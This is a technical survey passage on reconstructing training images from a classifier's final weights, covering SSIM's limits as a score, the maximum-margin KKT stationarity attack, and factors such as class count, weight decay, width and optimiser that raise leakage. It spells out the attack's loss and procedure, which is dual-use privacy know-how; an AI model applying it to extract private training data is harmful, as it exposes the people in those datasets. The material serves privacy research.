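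This matters for MNIST, where the digits are light strokes on a black background. Two digits match wherever both are blank, even if their strokes have nothing in common. For example, a crude handwritten 1 could be a white upright bar, 4 pixels wide and 20 tall, in the middle of a black 28-by-28 grid. An entirely black image scores about 0.28 against it with the 2004 window. Some video software uses a window of 8 by 8 equally weighted pixels. With that window, 10 of every 21 windows miss the bar altogether and the black image scores about 0.48, so an attack could get that score without recovering anything.

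The background can also lower the score of a good candidate. In windows that are nearly black, only the formula's small constants keep the score up. If the background is 0 in one image and 0.1, a dark grey, in the other, the luminance term in a blank window falls to about 0.01. A perfectly drawn bar on that grey background scores only about 0.5 with either window, hardly more than the black image scored with the 8-by-8 window. Faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about eight grey levels out of 255, halves the score of a blank window even if its mean stays the same. An SSIM on MNIST therefore depends heavily on how clean the background is, and the same score may mean something quite different on CIFAR-10, where fewer windows are blank.

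### Shifts, blur and noise

Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in several ways and scored each version against the original. The last column gives the scores from a variant of SSIM called CW-SSIM.

| Change | MSE | SSIM | CW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform change in brightness | 309 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Contrast stretched | 306 | 0.928 | 0.938 |
| Impulsive noise (isolated bad pixels) | 313 | 0.730 | 0.811 |
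| Blur | 308 | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| JPEG compression | 309 | 0.580 | 0.633 |
| Gaussian noise | 309 | 0.576 | 0.814 |
| Small clockwise rotation | 577 | 0.551 | 0.916 |
| Slight zooming out | 694 | 0.505 | 0.925 |
| Small shift to the right | 871 | 0.404 | 0.933 |
| Small shift to the left | 873 | 0.399 | 0.933 |

SSIM orders the first six rows much as a viewer would, although their MSE is nearly the same. It does badly on the last four. The shifted portraits look as good as the original, but they get the lowest scores in the table because SSIM compares each window only with the window at the same position. One would narrowly pass a threshold of 0.4 and the other would narrowly fail.

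Wang and Simoncelli (2005), in *Translation Insensitive Image Similarity in Complex Wavelet Domain*, designed CW-SSIM to tolerate small displacements. It breaks the images into small wave-like components and ignores a displacement that affects neighbouring components equally. They tested it on ten digit templates of 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as a CIFAR-10 picture. They shifted, scaled, rotated and blurred the templates to make 2,430 altered versions, then matched each version to the template with the best score. CW-SSIM chose correctly 97.7% of the time, MSE 59.6%, and ordinary SSIM, which was meant to improve on MSE, only 46.9%. SSIM's sensitivity to displacement probably matters less for a candidate from an MLP, whose first layer has separate weights for every pixel position, than for one from an image generator, which may reproduce a training picture slightly moved or cropped.

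If a candidate has the right pattern in a window but only half the contrast, the window still scores about 0.8. A candidate washed out by blur can therefore score well if its light and dark areas are in the right places. But blurring also removes fine detail, which lowers the correlation as well as the contrast.

### Colour, window size and pixel range

The 2004 formula is for a single channel. Wang and colleagues used only the brightness of their colour images, and many users still convert to grey first. *Understanding SSIM* shows that this can hide visible colour differences. It weakens the red, green or blue in a plain colour until the score drops to about 0.99, and by then the difference is easy to see. A green frog and an equally bright brown one could therefore match almost perfectly. Other users score the channels separately and combine the results, so a reported SSIM for colour images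 is ambiguous unless the paper states the method.

Window size matters most in small images. An 11-pixel window spans about 4% of the width of a 256-pixel image but a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image. At 256 by 256 pixels the structure term is 0.86, because the brightness hardly changes within a window and the formula's constants dominate. At 64 by 64 it is −0.10, and at 16 by 16 it is −0.90. The pair looks much the same at every size, so a score from a 32-pixel image can't be compared directly with one from a large photograph.

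SSIM scores also depend on the software used. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared a dozen implementations. On one collection of 3,000 distorted pictures, the rank correlation between SSIM and human ratings ranged from 0.605 to 0.755 across programs. The best results came from programs that shrink large images first, which makes no difference for 32-pixel images. Border handling does affect images that small. Some programs use only windows that fit entirely inside the picture, so more than half of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are never at the centre of a window. Others add artificial pixels beyond the edge. To reproduce the 2004 method with *structural_similarity*, a common Python function from scikit-image, users have to switch on Gaussian weights, set their width to 1.5 and change how the function computes covariance.

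The declared pixel range $L$ can distort the score more than any of these, because both constants grow with its square. Suppose the pixels in the window worked out above run from 0 to 1. If the user declares a range of 2, which is correct for pixels from −1 to 1, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.50. The same error raises the score for two faint, unrelated textures with standard deviations of 0.05 and equal means from 0.15 to 0.42. If the user declares 255, the original window scores 0.998, and even a black image scores 0.87 against a white one. ITK, an image-processing toolkit, assumes a range of 1 for images stored as decimal numbers unless the user sets another, so its documentation instructs users to set the range explicitly.

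A correctly declared range can cause the same problem if most of the picture is much darker than its brightest points. Ashesh, Deschamps and Jug (2024) call this saturation in *MicroSSIM*. They found that pure random noise scored much higher against a microscope image than against an ordinary photograph, although both scores should be about 0. To correct this, they subtract the background and rescale the images before computing the score.

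### How far SSIM agrees with people

Wang and colleagues originally tested SSIM by asking volunteers to rate 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs from bad to excellent. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and the other measures they tried. But the volunteers only judged the quality of damaged copies of known originals, and never had to decide whether two images showed the same thing. The plot of SSIM scores against ratings starts at 0.4, so the experiment shows little about what images with scores around or below that value look like.

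Later analyses are less favourable. *Understanding SSIM* argues that the index does not follow human vision, and gives many cases where it reports large errors in dark areas that viewers can hardly see, or misses obvious errors near strong edges. A black image and one with a grey level of 2 out of 255 are hard to tell apart, but their SSIM is only 0.62. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-to-Image Translation*, list underestimated blur and poor agreement with human perception among the known weaknesses of SSIM and PSNR. Both measures are widely used despite these weaknesses. In a review the paper cites, 84% of studies that generated magnetic resonance images used SSIM and 61% used PSNR.

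A common alternative is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a network already trained on photographs and adds up the weighted squared differences between the values computed at several layers. The result is a distance, so lower means more similar and 0 means no measured difference. Because those values respond to textures and shapes as well as exact pixels, changes that lower SSIM sharply can have little effect on LPIPS. The result also depends on the network's training data. Buzaglo and colleagues consider LPIPS ineffective for their images, which are at most 32 by 32 pixels, because its networks were trained on ImageNet photographs. For larger images, researchers can use several measures together. *Anchored or Drifting* (Łapacz and Pawlak, 2026), for example, uses MSE, LPIPS and SSIM to track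 how far a picture changes when a generator repeatedly processes its own output.

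## Reconstructing images from a classifier's final weights

Haim and colleagues used SSIM only to judge their results. Their attack never compares a candidate image with a real training image, because the attacker has none. It relies on a theorem that if training goes on long enough, the weights of certain networks satisfy an equation in which the training images appear. The attacker knows the weights and searches for images that make the equation hold.

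### The maximum-margin theorem

The theorem is easiest to understand for a linear classifier, which scores an image $x$ by $w \cdot x$. Suppose some $w$ classifies every training image correctly. Then $2w$ does too, with a lower logistic loss, and $4w$ has a lower loss still. Gradient descent therefore never arrives at a minimum. The weights keep growing, and only their direction settles down. Many directions may classify the training set perfectly, but training always ends up with the same one. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, credits Soudry and colleagues with the proof that it is the direction of the solution to

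$$\min_w \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Equivalently, among all vectors of the same length, it makes the lowest score as high as possible. That lowest score is the margin, so finding the vector is a maximum-margin problem. Researchers call the preference for this vector an implicit bias because the loss has no term that favors short vectors.

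The extension to deep networks covers those that are homogeneous, which means that for some number $L$ and every $c > 0$,

$$\Phi(c\,\theta; x) = c^L\, \Phi(\theta; x).$$

In an MLP with ReLU units, multiplying all the weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers of weights. This is because each layer contributes one factor of $c$, and a ReLU unit passes a positive factor on unchanged. The main networks in the 2022 experiments have three layers of weights, so doubling their weights makes the output eight times as large.

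Biases, which are constants added to a unit's sum, usually break the rule. In the second layer, the inputs have already grown by a factor of $c$ and the weights multiply them by another $c$, so the weighted sum grows by $c^2$ while the bias grows only by $c$. First-layer biases don't break the rule, because the pixels stay fixed and the weighted sum and bias both grow by $c$. Skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, also make a network non-homogeneous.

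The theorem combines results from Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*. Take a homogeneous ReLU network and train it on two classes with the logistic loss, using gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose that at some time the total loss drops below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An image exactly on the decision boundary costs that much by itself, so every training image must now be on the correct side. From then on the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges to that of a KKT point of

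$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

(Haim and colleagues print the loss threshold as 1, which is the value Lyu and Li use for the exponential loss.)

Lyu and Li proved that any direction the weights approach repeatedly is the direction of a KKT point. They did not prove that the weights settle on one direction, and on some smooth homogeneous functions gradient flow circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky proved that the weights do settle on one direction in ordinary networks.

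A KKT point does not necessarily solve the problem. Vardi compares it to a point where a function's gradient is zero, which may or may not be a minimum. For a linear classifier, the KKT conditions guarantee the best margin, but in a deep network they do not guarantee even a local optimum. This matters for explaining why networks generalise, but not for the attack, which needs only the conditions themselves.

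### The four conditions

At a KKT point $\tilde\theta$ there are multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, one per training image, such that:

- Stationarity: $\tilde\theta = \lambda_1 y_1 g_1 + \dots + \lambda_n y_n g_n$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on image $i$ with respect to the weights, taken at $\tilde\theta$. The weights are a sum over training images of multiplier times label times gradient.
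- Primal feasibility: $y_i \Phi(\tilde\theta; x_i) \ge 1$ for every $i$. Each training image scores at least 1 on the correct side.
- Dual feasibility: $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for every $i$.
- Complementary slackness: $\lambda_i = 0$ whenever $y_i \Phi(\tilde\theta; x_i) \ne 1$. An image that scores more than 1 contributes nothing to the sum.

The stationarity equation comes from setting to zero the gradient, with respect to $\theta$, of

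$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 - \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \left(y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i) - 1\right).$$

The first term has gradient $\theta$, and each constraint has gradient $y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$. At an optimum, no small change can shorten the weights without breaking a constraint. If $\theta$ had a component perpendicular to every constraint gradient, shrinking that component would shorten the weights and leave every score unchanged to first order. If a multiplier were negative, one could shorten the weights while raising that image's score, which the constraints allow. If an image scores well above 1, its constraint still holds after any small change, so its multiplier is zero.

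Suppose a linear classifier in two dimensions is trained on the points (1, 0) and (3, 3) with label +1, and (0, −1) with label −1. The shortest valid weight vector is (1, 1), which equals (1, 0) − (0, −1), with both multipliers equal to 1. The point (3, 3) scores 6 and has a multiplier of zero. If the developer had used (10, 2) instead, the weights would be the same, so an attacker could not tell from them which of the two points was in the training set. The same goes for any image away from the margin in a network that has fully converged.

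One can also see this in the training steps. In each step, image $i$ pushes the weights in the direction $y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ with strength

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{y_i \Phi(\theta; x_i)}}.$$

An image with an output of 5 on the correct side has a strength of about 0.0067, and one with an output of 10 has a strength of about 0.000045, roughly 150 times smaller. If the weights of a three-layer network then double, the outputs become 40 and 80, and the first image's strength is about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> times the second's. Late in training, almost all of the change in the weights comes from the images with the smallest outputs.

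It may seem odd that anyone could separate the images again once training has added them together. The reason is that there are many sums. In a network with one hidden layer, $\Phi(\theta; x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0, w_j \cdot x)$, the part of the stationarity equation that concerns unit $j$ is

$$w_j = a_j \sum_{i\,:\; w_j \cdot x_i > 0} \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i.$$

The weights of each hidden unit are a mixture of the margin images that activate it. Different images activate different units, so a thousand units can supply a thousand different mixtures of the same images. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where the units are linear and every image contributes to every unit. The equations then determine only one overall sum of the images, which no attacker can separate into individual images.

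### Building the attack

The attacker has $\theta$ but does not know the images, the multipliers or the size of the training set. Haim and colleagues choose a number of candidates $m$, treat the pixels of each candidate $x_i$ and its multiplier $\lambda_i$ as unknowns, and measure how badly the stationarity equation fails:

$$L_{\text{stationary}} = \Big\|\theta - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)\Big\|^2.$$

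A second term penalises negative multipliers:

$$L_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^m \max(-\lambda_i, 0).$$

The third term is an image prior. Haim and colleagues subtract the average training image from every picture, which leaves pixel values between −1 and 1, so a pixel $z$ outside that range costs

$$\max(z - 1, 0) + \max(-z - 1, 0),$$

averaged over the pixels of the candidate. A value of 1.3 costs 0.3 and any legal value costs nothing. The image experiments minimise $L_{\text{stationary}} + 5 L_\lambda + L_{\text{prior}}$. Nothing in this loss favours smooth pictures or recognisable objects, so if a frog appears among the candidates, its shape did not come from a prior about frogs.

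The loss omits primal feasibility and complementary slackness because both assume a margin of 1. Training converges only in direction, so the real weights are $c\,\tilde\theta$ for some $c$ that the attacker does not know, and the margin images score $c^L$ instead of 1. The other two conditions, stationarity and dual feasibility, hold at any scale. If $\tilde\theta$ satisfies the stationarity equation with multipliers $\lambda_i$, then $c\,\tilde\theta$ satisfies it with multipliers $c^{2-L}\lambda_i$, which have the same signs.

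The attacker labels half of the candidates +1 and half −1, and sets $m$ to at least $2n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. Each class then has at least $n$ candidates, which is enough however the real labels are split. The attacker needs only an upper bound on $n$, since surplus candidates need not spoil the solution. A surplus candidate can have a multiplier of zero, in which case its pixels can be anything, or several candidates can converge to the same training image and share its multiplier. In practice the attack penalises multipliers below a small positive number $\lambda_{\min}$, rather than only those below zero. This discourages multipliers of zero and pushes as many candidates as possible towards a margin image.

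ReLU units also make it harder to improve a candidate image. The stationarity term already contains a derivative of the network, and the attacker has to differentiate again with respect to the pixels. The derivative of a ReLU unit is a step, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. The step is flat on both sides, so its gradient doesn't show which way to move a pixel to switch a unit on or off. Haim and colleagues replace the step with the smooth curve $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha z})$, where $\alpha$ is between 10 and 500. At $\alpha = 100$ the curve rises from 0.27 to 0.73 as the unit's input goes from −0.01 to 0.01. They change only the derivative, so the network's output stays the same.

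A single run of the attack goes as follows:

1. Fill the $m$ candidates with random noise and draw each multiplier at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights at every candidate, add up the gradients with their labels and multipliers, and compare the sum with the actual weights.
3. Move all the pixels and multipliers a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.
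4. Repeat the second and third steps 100,000 times.

Later papers handle the multipliers more simply. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, write each one as a square plus $\lambda_{\min}$, so it cannot be negative and needs no penalty. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, which covers networks trained with squared error, removes the multipliers from the search. For any set of candidate images, the best multipliers solve an ordinary least-squares problem, so the attacker can compute them directly.

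### Twenty points on a circle

Haim and colleagues first tried the attack on data simple enough to plot. They placed 20 training points on a circle of radius 1, with alternating labels, and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 units per layer until it classified them all correctly. The attack began with 100 random points, 50 for each class, and used no prior.

The reconstruction recovered all 20 training points, with a little noise. Some of the other candidates were not near any training point, and many duplicated a point that another candidate had found. To remove these, Haim and colleagues deleted every candidate with a multiplier below 5, then went through the rest in random order and deleted any that lay within 0.03 of another. Neighbouring training points are about 0.31 apart, so this second step was unlikely to remove a real one. An attacker could do this without the training set,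 although the cut-offs suit this example.

These conditions are nearly ideal for the attack. Each of the network's weights, about a million in total, supplies one equation, and there are only 300 unknowns (two coordinates and a multiplier for each candidate). Because the labels alternate, the decision boundary has to pass between every pair of neighbours, which keeps all 20 points close to it.

### Five hundred images

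In their main experiments, Haim and colleagues attacked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which were each trained on 500 images and had test accuracies of 88.0% and 77.6% respectively. Both networks had the architecture $d$-1000-1000-1, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, with biases only in the first layer. Training ran for a million epochs (passes through the training set) with a step size of 0.01.

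Haim and colleagues started the first-layer weights from random values with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Buzaglo and colleagues describe the usual choice as a variance of about $1/d$, which for CIFAR-10 is a standard deviation of about 0.018, or 180 times as large. Small starting weights significantly improved the reconstructions. Haim and colleagues conjecture that small starting weights make the network converge faster to the direction of the KKT point.

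The theory partly supports this. The stationarity equation has no term for the initial weights, so whatever remains of them after training acts as an error. Lyu and Li show that the length of the weight vector grows only like $(\log T)^{1/L}$, where $T$ is the number of steps times the step size. A million steps of size 0.01 give $T$ = 10,000. If a three-layer network followed that formula exactly, its weight vector would not double in length from there until $T \approx 10^{32}$. At that rate, longer training cannot make large initial weights negligible, so it helps to start with small ones.

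Haim and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on each network, with 1,000 candidates per run, which produced 100,000 candidates per network. For each run, they drew four settings at random: the step size, the spread of the initial noise, the smoothing $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\min}$. A run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 50 hours for all 100, which is little computation compared with training the thousands of shadow models that Balle and colleagues needed. Many candidates ended as noise, so Haim and colleagues compared the candidates with the real training set to find the good ones.

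The best candidates were very similar to their training images, but slightly noisy. Haim and colleagues were not sure why, but they suggest that the search problem may be too complicated to solve precisely, or that the network may not have fully converged to a KKT point. They show the top 45 candidates for each network. They describe what they recovered as "a large portion" of the training set, but elsewhere they count the reconstructed images in dozens, and 45 out of 500 training images is 9%.

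Shen and colleagues repeated the attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images and found it less reliable than these pictures suggest. Its success was highly sensitive to the settings, and a single run often yielded only a few reasonable reconstructions. They also saw the candidates improve early in a run and then get worse while the loss kept falling. A real attacker can see the loss but not the quality of the candidates, and so cannot tell when to stop.

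Their remedy is to split candidates when progress stalls. They look for a candidate that sits on a ridge of the loss, replace it with two copies moved slightly to either side, and give each copy half the multiplier. On 500 MNIST digits, most reconstructions improved or stayed about the same. Many scores also rose on 500 CIFAR-10 images, but the reconstructions still did not look good overall.

### Recovery and the margin

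If the theory explains the attack, the recovered images should be the ones on the margin. Haim and colleagues tested this by plotting every CIFAR-10 training image as a point, with the network's output for that image on the horizontal axis and the highest SSIM that any reconstruction of it achieved on the vertical axis. The high scores, above about 0.4, belonged to images on the margin, where the output is smallest in size for each class. (This plot is also where the 0.4 threshold first appears, as an example of a good score.)

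The attack has no access to these outputs when it generates candidates, and its loss contains no condition on a candidate's score. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the attack works because of the stationarity equation. Anyone who holds the training set can also use the pattern to find the most exposed images, by running each image through the network and listing those with the smallest outputs.

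However, images on the margin are not always recovered. When Buzaglo and colleagues attacked a larger network trained on 5,000 images, most of the images lay on or near the margin, but only a few dozen were reconstructed with an SSIM above 0.4.

Haim and colleagues made the same plot for several training set sizes and architectures, and report that larger training sets made reconstruction harder. They argue that the attack can work because each weight gives one equation, and a network often has more weights than its training set has pixel values. The table lists the number of equations and unknowns for their CIFAR-10 networks, where the unknowns are the 3,072 pixel values and one multiplier for each of $2n$ candidates.

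| Hidden layers | Training images | Equations (weights) | Unknowns | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000-1000 | 50 | 4.07 million | 0.31 million | 72% |
| 1000-1000 | 100 | 4.07 million | 0.61 million | 74% |
| 1000-1000 | 500 | 4.07 million | 3.07 million | 78% |
| 1000-1000 | 1,000 | 4.07 million | 6.15 million | 79% |
| 100-100 | 500 | 0.32 million | 3.07 million | 77% |
| 1000-500-100 | 500 | 3.62 million | 3.07 million | 78% |
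| 1000-500-100-50 | 500 | 3.63 million | 3.07 million | 77% |

With 50 images there are 13 equations for every unknown, and with 1,000 there are fewer equations than unknowns. This agrees with the trend in the plots, but the count is only a rough guide. Images away from the margin drop out of the equations, so the number of unknowns that matter can be much smaller than the table shows. Because the equations are not linear, even having many more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution.

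### Comparison with simpler methods

Haim and colleagues tested whether ordinary model inversion would find the same pictures, by searching for inputs that make the network's output as large or as small as possible. On the circle, this found 7 of the 20 training points, those at a local peak or trough of the output. For the image networks, they produced 40,000 inverted images per dataset, using many starting points and settings. Most converged to similar blurry pictures, probably averages of a class.

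Another problem with inversion is that it drives the output towards extreme values, while the images that determine the weights have the smallest outputs.

Few training images are directly visible in the first layer's weights. Each of the layer's 1,000 units has one weight per pixel value, so an attacker can display a unit's weights as an image. On the circle, most of these weight vectors pointed towards a training point, but their length did not correspond to its distance. In the image networks, no more than three or four of the 1,000 resembled a training image, including an aeroplane from CIFAR-10 and a digit 8 from MNIST. This is what one would expect if each unit's weights mix several images, because a unit would display a single margin image only if it responded to that image alone, and nearly all units respond to several.

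### Networks outside the theorem

No real network meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Even the networks trained for a million epochs used ordinary gradient descent, and Lyu and Li's proof covers gradient descent only for smooth networks, which excludes those with ReLU units. Haim and colleagues also trained networks that depart from the theorem, or from their usual set-up, in other ways.

| Usual condition | What they used instead | Result |
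|---|---|---|
| Very long training | 10,000 epochs instead of a million | Very similar quality |
| Every training image classified correctly | An MNIST network that still made some errors | Many high-quality reconstructions |
| The whole training set in every step | Random batches of 50 | Reconstructed images still lay on the margin |
| Biases in the first layer only | Biases in all hidden layers | High-quality reconstructions |
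| Very small initial weights in the first layer | Standard initial weights | Lower quality, on networks trained on 10 and 50 images |

Only the change in the last row made the reconstructions much worse, and it is the only condition the theorem doesn't include. In the theorem, the starting weights make no difference. Vardi explains that results of this kind describe infinitely long training, and that the starting point can matter a great deal when training stops at some fixed accuracy. Even for a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks only like $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps, so each further reduction takes far more training.

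The result with biases in all hidden layers now has some theoretical support. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the convergence theorem to nearly homogeneous networks. As the weights grow, the terms that break the scaling rule become small compared with the rest, and the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point for the homogeneous part of the network.

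The choice of training algorithm could matter more, because it can change the equation itself. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) studies a family of steepest-descent methods and finds that each has its own maximum-margin problem, with its own measure of the weight vector's length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar results for two optimisers that developers use. With a different measure of length, the left side of the stationarity equation is no longer simply $\theta$. An attacker who applied the unadapted 2022 loss to such a network would fit images to the wrong equation, though the attack might still partly work, as it did in most rows of the table.

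### What Haim and colleagues left open

Haim and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were relatively small. They restricted the attack to fully connected layers because the search was harder for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The theorem covers convolutional networks, so the difficulty is finding the solution. They also leave open whether a better attack could recover images away from the margin.

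They did not prove that the solution is unique, and said it was "not entirely clear" why the search finds real training images. *No Prior, No Leakage* later proved that, without a prior, there can be an unlimited number of false solutions.

Buzaglo and colleagues list three further limits: the attack worked only on two-class networks, needed very small initial weights, and had been tried on at most 1,000 images. They relaxed all three in their own experiments. *ImpMIA* (2025) still describes this line of attack as limited to a few thousand training images and mostly to MLPs. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for membership inference instead of reconstruction. Its attacker already has a pool of real images and looks for the ones that best satisfy the conditions, so there is no need to search over pixels.

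## What makes a classifier's training images easier to recover

Buzaglo and colleagues extended the weights-only attack to more kinds of networks and found that some ordinary design choices let an attacker recover more images.

### More classes

A network with $C$ classes outputs one score per class. In the maximum-margin problem, the score of an image's correct class must exceed each of the other scores by at least 1. Each of these constraints has its own multiplier, so each image has $C - 1$ multipliers, or 4,500 in total for 500 images and ten classes. Buzaglo and colleagues first searched for all of them, but the attack failed.

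Most of those multipliers are zero, because an image usually has only one closest rival class. They therefore kept one multiplier per image and measured the distance to the nearest boundary only:

$$L = \Big\|\theta - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta\big[\Phi_{y_i}(\theta; x_i) - \max_{j \ne y_i} \Phi_j(\theta; x_i)\big]\Big\|^2.$$

The attack worked with this loss. They compared two networks with the usual two layers of 1,000 units, each trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The attack produced 40 reconstructions with an SSIM above 0.4 from the network trained on two classes of 250 images, and 101 from the network trained on ten classes of 50. They attribute the difference to the ten-class network having more margin images, since an image can lie close to the boundary with any of nine other classes. The ten-class network was also a poor classifier, with a test accuracy of 32%, compared with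 77% for the two-class network.

An appendix to the same paper reports a much larger effect. It compares networks with two, three, four, five and ten classes, each trained on 500 images. The ten-class network gave more than six times as many good reconstructions as the two-class one, while the ratio in the main comparison is about 2.5, although the two set-ups appear to be the same. The difference could come from how the two-class network was trained. The paper used a step size of 0.01 for binary classifiers and 0.5 for multiclass ones, and it doesn't say which applied to the two-class network in the appendix. More classes gave more good reconstructions in both experiments, but neither ratio is reliable.

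With 50 images per class, increasing the number of classes from two to ten produced more good reconstructions, even though it also increased the training set from 100 images to 500, which should make the attack harder.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is a common training option that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\left(\Phi(\theta; x_i), y_i\right) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{WD}}}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

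If training reaches a point where the gradient of this total is zero, then

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda_{\text{WD}}} \sum_{i=1}^n \ell'_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

where $\ell'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on image $i$ with respect to the network's output. This has the same form as the stationarity equation. The weights are again a sum of the images' gradients, each multiplied by a single number, so the same search can look for the images. But the derivation doesn't use the margin theorem. It holds for any differentiable loss, including the losses of regression networks, which predict a number instead of a class.

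For the squared error $(\Phi - y)^2$, the multiplier on each gradient is $2(y_i - \Phi(\theta; x_i))/\lambda_{\text{WD}}$. Images with larger errors contribute more, and an image that the network fits exactly contributes nothing. The multiplier can be negative, so the attack drops the penalty on negative multipliers. Buzaglo and colleagues trained networks to output +1 or −1 for CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and two similar losses, and recovered large portions of the training sets. As expected from the formula, the images with the highest loss were easier to recover, so they play the same role as margin images in a classifier.

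Weight decay also removes the need for tiny starting weights, because the stationarity equation then holds approximately once the gradient of the penalised loss is small, wherever the weights started. Without weight decay, a network can have almost no training loss while its weights are still far from satisfying the equation.

With 50 training images per class, networks with standard starting weights and some strengths of weight decay gave significantly more good reconstructions than networks with tiny starting weights and no weight decay. With weight decay, more training images lay on the margin, while the test error hardly changed. A developer who uses it may therefore expose more images without seeing a difference in accuracy. The attack also worked on some networks that misclassified part of their training set.

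This also made it possible to attack a convolutional network, which Haim and colleagues had not managed. Buzaglo and colleagues used a first layer of 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units, and trained the network on 500 images. Each filter has only 27 weights, so its weights could not look like a whole training image, as those of a few first-layer units in the MLPs did. However, the fully connected layer has about 30 million weights, so this network is still much closer to an MLP than to the deep convolutional networks that developers normally use.

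Increasing the size of the filters at first made recovery harder, and at some intermediate sizes many networks gave no good reconstructions. Recovery improved again as the filters approached 32 by 32 pixels, the full size of the image. At that size the network is essentially an MLP, so the improvement makes sense, but nobody has explained the failures at intermediate sizes.

### Width and the number of images

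Buzaglo and colleagues trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 5 to 1,000 units on 10 to 500 CIFAR-10 images. They could recover a larger share of the images when the networks were wider and the training sets smaller. With 10 training images, they could recover the whole set from classifiers with a width above 10, and from networks trained with squared error with a width above 50. With 500 images, they could recover at most 8%, or 40 images, even from the widest networks.

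The result for 10 images agrees well with a count of equations and unknowns, where each weight gives one equation. An MLP of width 10 has about 30,800 weights, and ten images with their multipliers have 30,730 unknowns, so the equations start to outnumber the unknowns at about the width where recovery becomes complete. The count is a poor guide for 500 images. At a width of 1,000 there are 4.07 million weights and 1.54 million unknowns, more than two equations for each unknown, yet most of the images are not recovered. Some are missed because they are away from the margin, and some of the rest probably because the search is difficult.

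*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* also finds that the reconstruction error falls as networks get wider, for 100 training points and an attacker who knows the initial weights. The paper adds another factor, the number of dimensions in which the data vary. In many MNIST digits, for example, the pixels near the edge are always black, so the attacker has nothing to find there. For networks with a random, fixed first layer, the authors prove that the width sufficient for approximate recovery depends on the dimension of the subspace containing the data, not on the number of pixels.

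An attacker does not know that subspace in advance. But in a network with one hidden layer, training changes each unit's first-layer weights by a weighted sum of training images, so the change in these weights largely reveals the subspace. The attacker can search only that subspace and then use only the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10 and artificial data, this worked better than searching over all pixel values.

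### The optimiser

Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, tested whether the choice of optimiser affects how many training images an attacker can recover. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam rescales the steps so that weights with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions.

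For SGD, the maximum-margin problem measures the weights by the ordinary length of the weight vector, and for an idealised Adam by the largest single weight, ignoring its sign. For Muon, the measure is the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The measure determines what the attacker's equation looks like. Write

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

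for the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients, and suppose a network had only four weights, (3, 3, −3, 1). With SGD, $r$ must be a positive multiple of (3, 3, −3, 1), so the attacker can check every entry. With Adam, only the weights tied for the largest size count. The first two entries of $r$ must not be negative, the third must not be positive, and the fourth must be zero. An $r$ of (5, 1, −2, 0) would be acceptable, and the requirement would be exactly the same if the fourth weight were 2 instead of 1.

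Habani and colleagues call this property weight-specificity and define it as the number of independent continuous quantities that the requirement on $r$ takes from the weights. This number is one less than the number of weights for SGD and zero for Adam, where only the positions and signs of the largest weights matter. Muon's value lies between these two. In each layer, $r$ must follow the directions that the weight matrix stretches most, which fixes 1,998 quantities for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with one such direction.

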